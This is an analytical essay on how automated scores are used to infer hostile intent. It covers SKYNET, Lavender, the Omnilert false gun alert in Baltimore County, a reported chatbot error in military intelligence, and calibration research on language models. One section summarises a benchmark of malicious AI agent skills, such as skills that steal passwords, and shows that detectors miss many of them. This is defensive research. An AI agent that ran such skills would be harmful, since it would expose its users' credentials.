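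SKYNET probably did not produce the claim that Zaidan was a member of al-Qaeda. He already had a number in the government's terrorist database, and officials declined to explain why. An analyst might have thought the high score confirmed that earlier entry. But a reporter who covers al-Qaeda has to make many of the same journeys as its couriers, whether or not he belongs to it, so the score was poor evidence of membership even if his phone did move like a courier's.

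There was still a reason to watch Zaydan's phone. Bin Laden worried that somebody might follow journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera", to a meeting. A reporter's movements can lead to al-Qaeda's leaders even if he is only going to interview them.

### A list for analysts or a list of targets

The NSA would not explain how it used SKYNET's results. Some critics feared that the results led to drone strikes. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014, "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations rather than the content of the calls. The blog emptywheel said Zaidan was lucky that the system had not killed him yet. However, the second set of slides shows a person reviewing the travel reports, adding information and deciding which to pursue, and the findings in the courier slides are described as preliminary. This suggests that SKYNET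 was more likely to produce leads for analysts than a list of people to kill.

Zaidan sued the American government, arguing that it had put him on its "Kill List" because he was on SKYNET's list. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in 2018 that he had no standing. The judge assumed for the purpose of the ruling that he was on SKYNET's list, but found "no evidence of fact or logic" that everyone on it was also on the Kill List. Zaidan had not named anyone on SKYNET's list whom the United States had targeted. The judge ruled on what Zaidan had alleged, and the government did not have to reveal what it did with the list. The judge let a claim by another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, who had narrowly escaped five strikes in Syria, proceed, but later ended that case because the government invoked state secrets, Techdirt reports.

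The harm caused by errors in the list depends on how people use it. If an analyst investigates a high-scoring phone and finds that it belongs to a bus driver, the error has wasted an afternoon of work, but if officers treat the same score as sufficient reason for a strike, the driver may be killed.

### How Lavender reportedly chose people

Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine (*‘Lavender’*, 2024) that the army had used scores from a system called Lavender in Gaza. By their account, the system analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated nearly everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

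Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". This method trains a program on data about some people whom the army has labelled as militants and many others whom nobody has labelled. The program looks for people in the second group who resemble those in the first. Nobody has confirmed that the unlabelled people are harmless, so it is hard to measure how often the program is wrong about them.

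The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, had described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. He gave examples of features that could raise a person's rating, including belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Lavender's features may differ. If it used phone changes and house moves, the war would have made them much less informative. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli military ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and one of +972's sources said that Palestinians change phones all the time in war.

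Officers chose the rating at which a person became a potential target. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said they were under constant pressure to find more targets and lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of them. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. The total also depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative, and broader definitions brought in police and civil defence workers. A man could therefore become a target without any change in his behaviour or in what the army knew about him.

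### What the checked sample measured

The sources said that officers at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90% of the time. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's results without examining the underlying intelligence.

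If that error rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender marked 3,700 of them wrongly. That is about 0.16% of Gaza's other residents, close to the 0.18% false-alarm rate of SKYNET's first random forest. Lavender's 10% sounds far worse than SKYNET's 0.18% because it is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, while SKYNET's figure is the share of innocent people's phones that it flagged. Lavender's error rate may have been higher than 10% on days when officers lowered the threshold, since mistakes were probably more common among people with lower ratings.

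The result depended more on what the checkers counted as correct than on the sample size, since a sample of 300 would have a margin of error of only about three percentage points. Suppose that 100 marked people include 70 fighters, 20 police officers and civil defence workers employed by the Hamas-run government, and 10 people with no connection to Hamas. The system is 90% accurate if checkers accept any affiliation with Hamas, but 70% accurate if they accept only fighters. The magazine first gives the 90% as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas, but then changes the definition by treating the other 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing.

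One source asked whether someone who helps Hamas without pay, or who has left it, counts as an operative. Another, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included civil defence workers. If the checkers also defined "operative" that loosely, they would have counted similar people as correctly identified. They may also have relied on the same surveillance data as the program and repeated its mistakes, such as linking a second-hand phone to its previous owner. Captured Hamas membership records would have been a better check, because they would not have depended on the army's definition or its phone data.

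B. described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups' military wings have no women. This check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or had inherited his brother's phone. B. still trusted the statistics more than the judgment of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair argument against letting grieving soldiers choose targets by themselves, but it does not explain why nobody was required to examine the evidence about each man.

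### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. IDF (2024) says it is "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence and says that being listed there is not enough to make someone a target. Under its rules, a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and a commander decides whether to strike.

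The military also denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the claims of +972's unnamed sources. In a February 2023 presentation, however, a Unit 8200 officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. He explained that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. Lavender could still be a separate database, but the officer's description is good evidence that the military had a tool of the kind it denied using.

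Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, suggests that the military is describing how officers were supposed to use Lavender, while the sources are describing what happened under the pressure of war. He points out that the air force reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, which left little time for careful review. But +972's sources say Lavender was approved about two weeks into the war, so the early pace is weak evidence of how officers used it later. A former military lawyer replied that lawyers do not have to review every target, and that Elliott should have treated accounts from unnamed sources with more caution.

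Elliott's explanation is plausible, because written rules do not show how closely officers followed them. The military could support its account by publishing how long analysts spent on each suggestion and how many they rejected. Its statement, last updated in October 2026, still contains the denial but no such figures. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used these tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. The evidence that Israel built a system for scoring people is therefore stronger than the evidence of how officers used the scores.

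### Membership, past acts and present intent

The Israeli rules treat people as lawful targets if they belong to an organised armed group or directly take part in hostilities. Membership alone is enough, as it is for a group that American forces have declared hostile. The membership rule matters because +972's sources said that the army usually bombed the men Lavender had marked when they were at home, often at night, and not fighting.

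Membership in a militant group, past acts and present intent do not always occur together. A man may have fought for Hamas and since left it, or he may belong to it and have no plan to attack anyone. Someone else may plan an attack without belonging to any group.

| Claim | SKYNET's travel and phone records | The data that Lavender reportedly used |
|---|---|---|
| He belongs to the group | Weak evidence, because other people make similar journeys | Better evidence if he has many contacts with known members, though relatives and colleagues do too |
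| He has carried messages or fought | Can place his phone on a route, but not show what he carried | Photographs or battlefield reports could show him fighting, if the system had them |
| He means to do harm now | Almost none | Almost none from contacts and changes of phone |

Human Rights Watch objects that scoring a whole population creates a presumption that some of its members are lawful targets, while under the laws of war people are presumed to be civilians. The objection is strongest if officers treat a high rating as proof of membership in a militant group. An analyst who uses the rating only to decide whose file to open can still presume that the person is a civilian.

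Private conversations could reveal more about people's plans than their journeys do. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 was training a language model on millions of intercepted conversations. A conversation can include an explicit plan to attack, but people also joke, boast and speak in anger, so an analyst would still need to establish whether the speaker meant it.

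### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped American forces choose targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If the reports about old intelligence are right, the attackers misidentified the building. Up-to-date information could have corrected that error without anyone working out what the people inside intended. More accurate records of Zaidan's journeys, by contrast, would only have confirmed that he travelled like a courier.

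## The school gun alarm in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, software connected to the security cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a bag of crisps as a possible gun. Safety officials looked at the picture and cancelled the alert within two minutes. Seventeen minutes later, armed police arrived anyway and detained four football players who were waiting for a lift home from practice.

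### From the camera to the police

Gun Detect, software from the Virginia company Omnilert, searches footage from a school's existing cameras. According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), the software estimates how likely an object is to be a weapon, and if the estimate is high enough, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the picture and either discard it or forward it to the school district.

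According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety validate or cancel each alert, and they notify the police if they validate it. Principals and other staff receive the alerts only "for awareness purposes". The alert on 20 October did not follow this procedure.

| Time | Who | What they had | What they did |
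|---|---|---|---|
| By 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff | A picture that the software had flagged | Forwarded it as a possible gun |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police department official who works with schools | The alert and its picture | Cancelled the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal | The alert and its video, but had not noticed the cancellation | Reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer who works with the school |
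| Soon after | The resource officer | The principal's report | Called the local precinct, because school hours were over |
| 7:23 | The first officer to arrive | A report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" | Responded to that report |

Fifteen people received the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner, and ten of them worked for the police department. One of the three officials who cancelled it also worked there. The department called its response appropriate for the information provided, according to Particle.news' *Bodycam Shows Teen Handcuffed After AI Flags Doritos Bag as Gun*. This is a better defence of the officers who responded than of the department, because one of its own employees had helped cancel the alert.

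The message also changed before it reached the officers. The district stresses that Omnilert's alerts concern "objects, not individuals", but the officers were responding to a report about a person. Somebody had dropped the doubt about the object and added the word "suspicious", although the software does not assess behavior. The phrase may just be a standard category for such calls, but officers who hear it will expect to meet someone dangerous.

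### What the students allege

On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. No court has yet tested their account. The 90% confidence score in many news stories comes from this lawsuit. *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), a press release from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, alleges that the system reported a 90% probability of a gun on campus. Even if the figure is right, it concerned how an object looked, not what anybody meant to do.

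Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's report on the complaint, reports the allegation that the principal opened the alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, then sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. If this is true, somebody at the precinct could have looked at the picture before sending officers. The complaint also says that at least six police cars came, and that an officer explained "it's the Omnilert" only after the search.

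The students say that officers handcuffed and searched all four of them, but official statements in 2025 mentioned a search of only one. The principal's letter to parents, quoted in AI Incident Database's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025), described the other students as witnesses. WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) supports the students' account, reporting that body-camera footage shows officers approaching them with guns drawn and then handcuffing them. Taki Allen, the 16-year-old who had been holding the crisps, told a television station that he had wondered whether he was about to die.

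The district had a procedure for reviewing alerts, and the reviewers reached the right answer, but it had no reliable way to make their answer final. The complaint therefore exaggerates when it accuses officials of having "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*).

### The Inspector General's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and reported in November 2025 that the software had reacted to more than the bag. The Baltimore Banner explains that Allen was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at an angle near his hip or pocket, and that the movement and position of his hand contributed to the alert. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed. Omnilert blamed the lighting and other problems with the image.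 Allen, who says police showed him the picture, thought it "looked like a bag of chips". Omnilert declined to share the picture with The Baltimore Banner, citing its privacy policy.

The investigators found no bias in the alert and noted that the software does not consider race or gender. Not considering race is weak evidence against bias, because a program that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with dark-skinned people, for example if it is worse at distinguishing dark hands from dark objects. Comparing false-alert rates between groups would be a better test. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white, which testing the software could not show.

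Investigators heard that administrators had received training in person before the district switched the system on, but could not verify this because nobody provided attendance logs. They found there had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. They also found that the district's procedures allowed a cancelled alert to reach the police as a possible live threat. The principal had no role in validating alerts, but could start a police response by reporting one to the resource officer.

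Part of the fault lay in how the alert appeared on a phone. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the picture. According to the report, someone doing this could overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators of trying to reach the safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds. The principal was mistaken in thinking the gun alert was still open, but someone who believes that and cannot reach the safety office has a good reason to call for help.

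The Inspector General recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year for executive staff and the police. The number of recipients matters because any one of them may miss a cancellation and call the police. If each of 15 recipients independently has a 2% chance of missing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%.

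The district said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November. It also said the report affirmed what it had already told the public.

### How many alerts needed the police

According to Matthews, the Inspector General found that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts the service forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would produce about 400 alerts for the district, and fewer than four would require notifying the police.

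The lawsuit cites the report for a claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this does not follow, because some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But the Inspector General's figure counts decisions about involving the police, and even a call to the police does not establish that there was a gun. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert brought officers to Parkville High School, where they searched and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

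The figure does suggest that the alleged 90% was poorly calibrated, unless such high scores are rare.

### If Allen had been holding a gun

The police response followed from two errors. First, the software and Omnilert's reviewers misidentified an ordinary object as a possible gun. Then people passed on the alert as a report of a dangerous person. Safety officials corrected the first error, but the correction did not reach the people who were treating Allen as dangerous.

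A perfect gun detector would have spared Allen because it would not have produced an alert, but it would not help anyone judge the intent of a person who does have a gun. Suppose a camera correctly detects a pistol in someone's hand near the school entrance. The person might be a guard checking his weapon, an actor rehearsing with a disabled pistol, or an attacker. All three could produce the same alert, but the guard's uniform or the drama club's timetable would help tell them apart.

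The holder might also be a student who brought a gun to impress his friends or because somebody threatened him. He may not intend to shoot anyone, but the school still has to get the gun away from him because he could kill someone by accident. In his case, a correct detection is enough reason to call the police, even if nobody knows what he intends.

The officers' beliefs about his intent will still affect how they approach him and interpret his reactions. The complaint alleges that one officer told the Kenwood students as he left, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". A frightened teenager with a bag of crisps might well run. Officers who have come to find an armed attacker could take this as confirmation of hostile intent, as soldiers in Afghanistan did when people ran from approaching troops.

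Local knowledge can help identify the guard and the actor, which is a reason not to cut the list of recipients too far. Omnilert's reviewers have a picture, but a principal may know about a rehearsal or that football practice has just finished. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* suggests a change that would work with a list of any length. The police dispatch system would log cancellations automatically, and dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending officers. A dispatcher could then have stopped the response at 7:17, no matter who had missed the text message.

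### The case for fast alerts

Omnilert and the district defended the system after the incident. Superintendent Myriam Rogers said it "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Omnilert expressed regret but told CNN that "the process functioned as intended". When the students sued a year later, the company apologised and said that what they went through "should not have happened". It still defended sending anything that could be a firearm to trained reviewers, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". The district declined to comment on the lawsuit.

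Omnilert has good reason to flag doubtful objects, since a person can quickly discard a false alert and a missed gun may lead to deaths. The company points out that safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that everyone who had received it was notified. But Omnilert's own reviewers had forwarded the picture, and its text messages made the cancellation easy to miss, so the process as a whole did not work well.

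At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. If the gun had been real and the safety officials had called for help at 7:06, an equally quick response would have brought an officer at 7:12, eight minutes after the alert. Skipping the officials' review would have saved two of those minutes, and an attacker can kill several people in that time. But if fewer than one forwarded alert in 100 needs the police, skipping the review would send them to more than 99 unnecessary calls for every necessary one.

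An early warning also requires a visible gun. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed another student at Antioch High School in Nashville, where the district uses Omnilert. A student he injured has sued the company, alleging that the system was running but did not identify the handgun before the first shots. The student also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the weapon's visibility limit the system. These allegations are also untested.

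Baltimore County has offered little public evidence that the system prevents shootings. Julian Jones, a county councilman who had called for a review, said school and police officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes". The district published his statement without describing the examples, so a "bad outcome" could be a planned shooting or a fight over a replica gun. The Department of Homeland Security gave Omnilert a SAFETY Act designation in 2025, according to The Kansas City Defender. That law limits the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism technology, and the designation does not establish that the product has stopped an attack.

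It would be hard to measure how many shootings the system prevents, even with full records. Omnilert says that more than 600 schools use its technology. At a hypothetical rate of one serious shooting per 10,000 schools each year, 600 schools without the system would expect one shooting in about 17 years, so several years without a shooting would be almost no evidence of its effect. Counting the guns that staff find after alerts would be quicker. But a student caught with a gun might never have fired it, so counting the discovery as a prevented shooting assumes that the student intended to shoot.

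## Reporting what the evidence supports

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated among American forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The forces prepared to intercept the ship, but just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) bases this account on four unnamed people who spoke to CNN.

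*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the mistake reportedly happened. An analyst at a special operations command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and generated a conclusion about what was on board. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as an intelligence report in the usual format. The familiar format apparently led readers to take it for ordinary analysis, much as the police at Kenwood High School took a cancelled gun alert for an ordinary call about a suspicious person.

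According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four sources described plans to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) describes a letter in which three senators asked for inspectors general to investigate, and Wilkinson's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026) describes one in which two members of the House requested a briefing by 11 November. Both letters rely on press reports about the ship, and the many news sites that repeated the story all got it from CNN, so none of them confirms it.

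CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. The chatbot may have misread a correct manifest, invented something to fill a gap, or repeated an error from one of its sources. The senators call the episode a "potential AI-hallucination", and the qualifier is appropriate because only the second of these would be a hallucination in the usual sense.

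Even a correct identification of the cargo would not have established what it could be used for or what the buyer intended. A vacuum pump might go into a plant that enriches uranium or a factory that coats spectacle lenses, and the shipowner may not know which the buyer has in mind. Describing the cargo as "components for a nuclear weapons programme" makes claims about what it is, how it could be used and why it was bought, although a manifest normally lists only the goods and the parties to the shipment.

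American analysts had made this mistake before, without using a chatbot. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA knew the alloy and the dimensions, and it was right that engineers could turn such tubes into centrifuges for enriching uranium, though not easily. It concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction found that the tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets, as Department of Energy analysts had suspected.

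### Words for likelihood

Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to stop doubtful judgements from being treated as fact as they pass from reader to reader. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for national estimates, gives the example of an officer describing an aerial photograph. The officer reports a new airfield with a runway 10,000 feet long. He says it is almost certainly a military airfield. He then says that its owners could easily lengthen the runways and make it a staging base for strategic bombers, and that they possibly will. The photograph establishes the first statement and gives some support to the second. The third concerns a decision that the owners may not yet have made.

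Kent also gave an example from his own office, which warned in 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was "a serious possibility". The warning was based mainly on their military and propaganda preparations, and no attack followed. When a State Department official asked what the phrase meant, Kent said he had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, and their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%.

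Sherman Kent proposed giving each phrase for likelihood a numerical range, so that "probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 percentage points. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for American analysts, has included a similar scale since 2015. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "almost certain" 95% to 99%, and matching terms cover the low end.

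The directive also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgement is. Confidence depends on the amount and quality of the information and on how well the analyst understands the subject. Somebody who has examined a coin can have high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. An analyst might think it likely that a ship carries centrifuge parts but have low confidence in that judgement, because it depends on one chatbot's reading of one document. The directive forbids stating likelihood and confidence in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them.

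A classifier's confidence score is closer to what the directive calls likelihood. A reader who knows the word "confidence" from intelligence reports could easily mistake "confidence: 0.97" on a screen for a judgement that the evidence is sound.

Under the directive, analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, distinguish information from their own assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. If CNN's account is accurate, the report on the Chinese ship seems to have failed the first requirement, because officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they investigated. The senators want "strong tradecraft standards" to ensure that no intelligence report contains an error generated by AI. No standard can guarantee that, but one can require analysts to state which sentences came from a chatbot and whether anyone compared them with the manifest. Schuler notes CNN's finding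 that American agencies have no single rule for verifying AI output.

### Rival explanations

A well-chosen word for likelihood is of little use if the analyst has considered only one explanation. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), the former CIA officer Richards Heuer wrote that analysts usually settle on the first answer that seems satisfactory and then collect support for it. His alternative, the analysis of competing hypotheses, begins with a list of every reasonable explanation and a list of the evidence, including things that should have happened but did not. The analyst puts the explanations across the top of a table, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and judges how well it fits each of them. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well does not help the analyst choose among them. Heuer compared it to a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient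 is ill but not which illness the patient has.

The analyst then tries to reject explanations, and usually prefers the one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it. In Heuer's remaining steps, the analyst checks how far the conclusion depends on a few items of evidence that could be wrong or planted, reports how likely each explanation is, and lists future events that would change the ranking. The method is an informal version of the likelihood ratio, applied to several hypotheses.

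In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board asked for something similar after reviewing how analysts had handled the war scare of 1983. It proposed three scenarios that the 1984 estimates could have set out in full. Soviet leaders might have been spreading propaganda and deception to slow the American military build-up. Factions in the Kremlin might have exaggerated the American threat in a struggle for power, or to excuse the state of the economy. Or the leaders might really have believed that the United States was seeking the superiority needed for a first strike. Heuer's table for these scenarios could look like this, although analysts would argue about several of the entries.

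| Evidence available by 1984 | Propaganda | Kremlin infighting | Real fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet officials publicly accused the United States of planning a first strike | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| The head of KGB foreign intelligence told senior subordinates in secret that they must help prevent a surprise attack | Unlikely, unless he expected a leak | Possible | Expected |
| The navy shortened the time its missile submarines needed to get ready | Possible, as a show of force | Unlikely | Expected |
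| The Soviet Union did not mobilise generally | Expected | Expected | Possible, if leaders feared a later attack |

The public accusations do not help analysts choose a column, no matter how many they collect. The secret instructions are much more useful, but an analyst who relied on them would also want to know whether Moscow suspected the West was reading them.

The Board wanted each scenario weighted by the probability that it was correct and by the risk to the United States of rejecting it if it was. Suppose analysts in 1984 had put the probability of propaganda at 50%, infighting at 30% and real fear at 20%, and had judged that wrongly dismissing real fear would be 100 times as damaging as wrongly dismissing either of the others. Multiplying the two weights gives 50 for propaganda, 30 for infighting and 2,000 for real fear. Real fear would then have deserved most of the president's attention,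 even though it was the least probable scenario.

A high weight does not imply an aggressive response. If the other side is frightened, raising one's own readiness is about the worst thing to do. American officers avoided doing so during Able Archer.

The Board thought that analysts who aim for a single strong conclusion are likely to assume that adversaries think as they do, and to underestimate change, because the safest forecast is that tomorrow will resemble today. It was not asking for more dissenting opinions or for agencies to argue against each other. It also doubted that reorganisation would help, and thought estimates would improve only if their readers insisted on better ones.

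Heuer's last step is to identify signs to watch for. In 1984, one such sign might have been how Soviet forces behaved when NATO made an exercise smaller or announced it earlier. Frightened commanders would have had a reason to relax, while propagandists would have lost some of their material and might have looked for more.

### Tests of these methods

Heuer's method has done rather badly in experiments. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned it with colleagues from the same intake who had not. Both groups used statistics about four invented tribes to judge how likely a person was to belong to each. The trained analysts were better at recognising which information was useful, but their judgments were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, and then averaging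 across analysts, worked much better, cutting the error by 61%.

This is a fair test of how people combine evidence, but it could not detect what may be the method's main benefit, which is helping people think of explanations that others have missed. The researchers supplied all four answers, so participants had no chance to come up with their own. In the cases of the Iranian airliner and the man digging by the road, the omitted explanation was true or might well have been.

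An earlier experiment was closer to a question of intent. In *Confirmation bias in complex analyses* (2008), Lehner and colleagues had 24 people investigate whether an accident or a sailor's deliberate act caused a real explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. The method reduced the tendency to favour evidence for an existing belief, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis. With so few participants, this difference is not very reliable.

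The evidence for using numbers is better. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman and colleagues, 2018) rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events to the precision of verbal scales like the directive's. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts and found them well calibrated, if slightly too cautious. Analysts can therefore give well-calibrated probabilities for their judgements. But researchers could check these forecasts only because they later knew whether the events had happened, and they can seldom check a forecast about intent this way.

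### Confidence and abstention in language models

The analyst in the Chinese ship case got the evidence through a chatbot, so it matters whether a chatbot's stated confidence is reliable. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) found that it often was not. The exam is a set of very hard questions, some with pictures, and it required each model to state its confidence in its answers. The first models tested answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly, with calibration errors above 70 percentage points. Part of this gap between confidence and accuracy arose because the researchers kept questions that leading models had already got wrong. Newer models also answer far more of the questions correctly. But an analyst who had asked one of those early models for its confidence would have learned almost nothing about whether to believe its answer.

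Kirichenko and colleagues (2025) tested whether 20 models abstain, or decline to answer, when the evidence is too weak. Their *AbstentionBench* contains questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. A model that has only a photograph, for example, lacks the information to answer "Why is this man digging?" The researchers found that extra training in reasoning made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even though it makes them better at solving problems.

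Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) offer a plausible explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. OpenAI compared two of its own models on short factual questions. The older one declined to answer 1% of them and got 75% wrong, while the newer one declined 52% and got 26% wrong. The older model was still slightly more accurate, at 24% against 22%, and would have ranked first in a table that listed only accuracy.

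"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, it gains one point for a right answer and loses nine for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the expected gain of 0.9 points equals the expected loss of 0.1 × 9, so answering with less confidence loses points on average.

Models that take images can also report what is usually there instead of what the image shows. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo et al., 2025) tested leading models on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with five legs or a sports logo with an extra stripe. The models could count correctly in the unaltered pictures, but they were right only about 17% of the time in the altered ones, where they usually gave the normal number. A model that misses a visible fifth leg because dogs have four might just as easily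 report a bomb that isn't visible because men who dig beside roads in war reports are usually planting one.

That last step is a conjecture, because these tests concern facts, not motives. Researchers could test it by showing a model a video of a man digging and asking what the man is doing. They would count the answers that give a purpose, then repeat the question with "suspect" in place of "man". They would also need videos in which something makes the purpose clear, such as a water company's van beside the hole, because otherwise a model that refused every question about intent would get a perfect score.

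### Labels that leave intent undecided

Programs learn what to classify as malicious partly from how people label their training data, and computer security offers an example of careful labelling. *Malicious SkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an AI agent new abilities. A malicious skill might steal passwords. Thirteen public collections already existed, but they used words such as "malicious" on different grounds. In some, researchers had watched the skills do harm. In others, an automatic scanner had flagged them and nobody had looked further.

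Wang and colleagues recorded intent, origin and evidence in separate fields. They did not label a skill "malicious" if the original source supported only calling it vulnerable, suspicious, dual-use or flagged by a scanner. A vulnerable skill contains a weakness that somebody else could exploit, and its author may simply have made a mistake. The team was equally strict about calling a skill harmless. They kept only 2,251 of the 48,217 benign candidates for the main pool, because the absence of a scanner warning is weak evidence that a skill is harmless. They also excluded 34 skills that some sources had labelled malicious and others benign.

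The field for a skill's origin matters because researchers wrote many of the malicious skills, or inserted the harmful parts, to test defences. These skills would do harm if somebody installed them, but the researchers meant to prevent harm. "Malicious" in this collection therefore describes what a skill is built to do, which may differ from what its author wanted.

Training on well-labeled skills did not produce a good detector. The best of three programs that learned from the text of the skills did well when tested on skills from the same sources as its training examples. On skills from new sources, it caught 95.6% of the malicious ones but also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. If 1% of the skills in an unfamiliar marketplace were malicious, a flag would raise the probability that a given skill was malicious from 1% to about 1.5%. The commercial and open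 scanners that rarely flagged benign skills missed most of the malicious ones.

The test also had only two possible answers, because the researchers had set the doubtful cases aside. A program that screens new skills will encounter doubtful cases every day, so it needs a third answer for them, and people need to decide in advance what happens when the program gives that answer.

### When a small probability is enough

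Honest labels and probabilities can look like an excuse for inaction, but people often have good reason to act on something they do not believe. Let p be the probability that intent is hostile. If people act and intent was harmless, they pay the cost of a false alarm. If they do nothing and intent was hostile, they pay the cost of a miss. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p × cost of miss > (1 − p) × cost of false alarm

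and rearranging gives

p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

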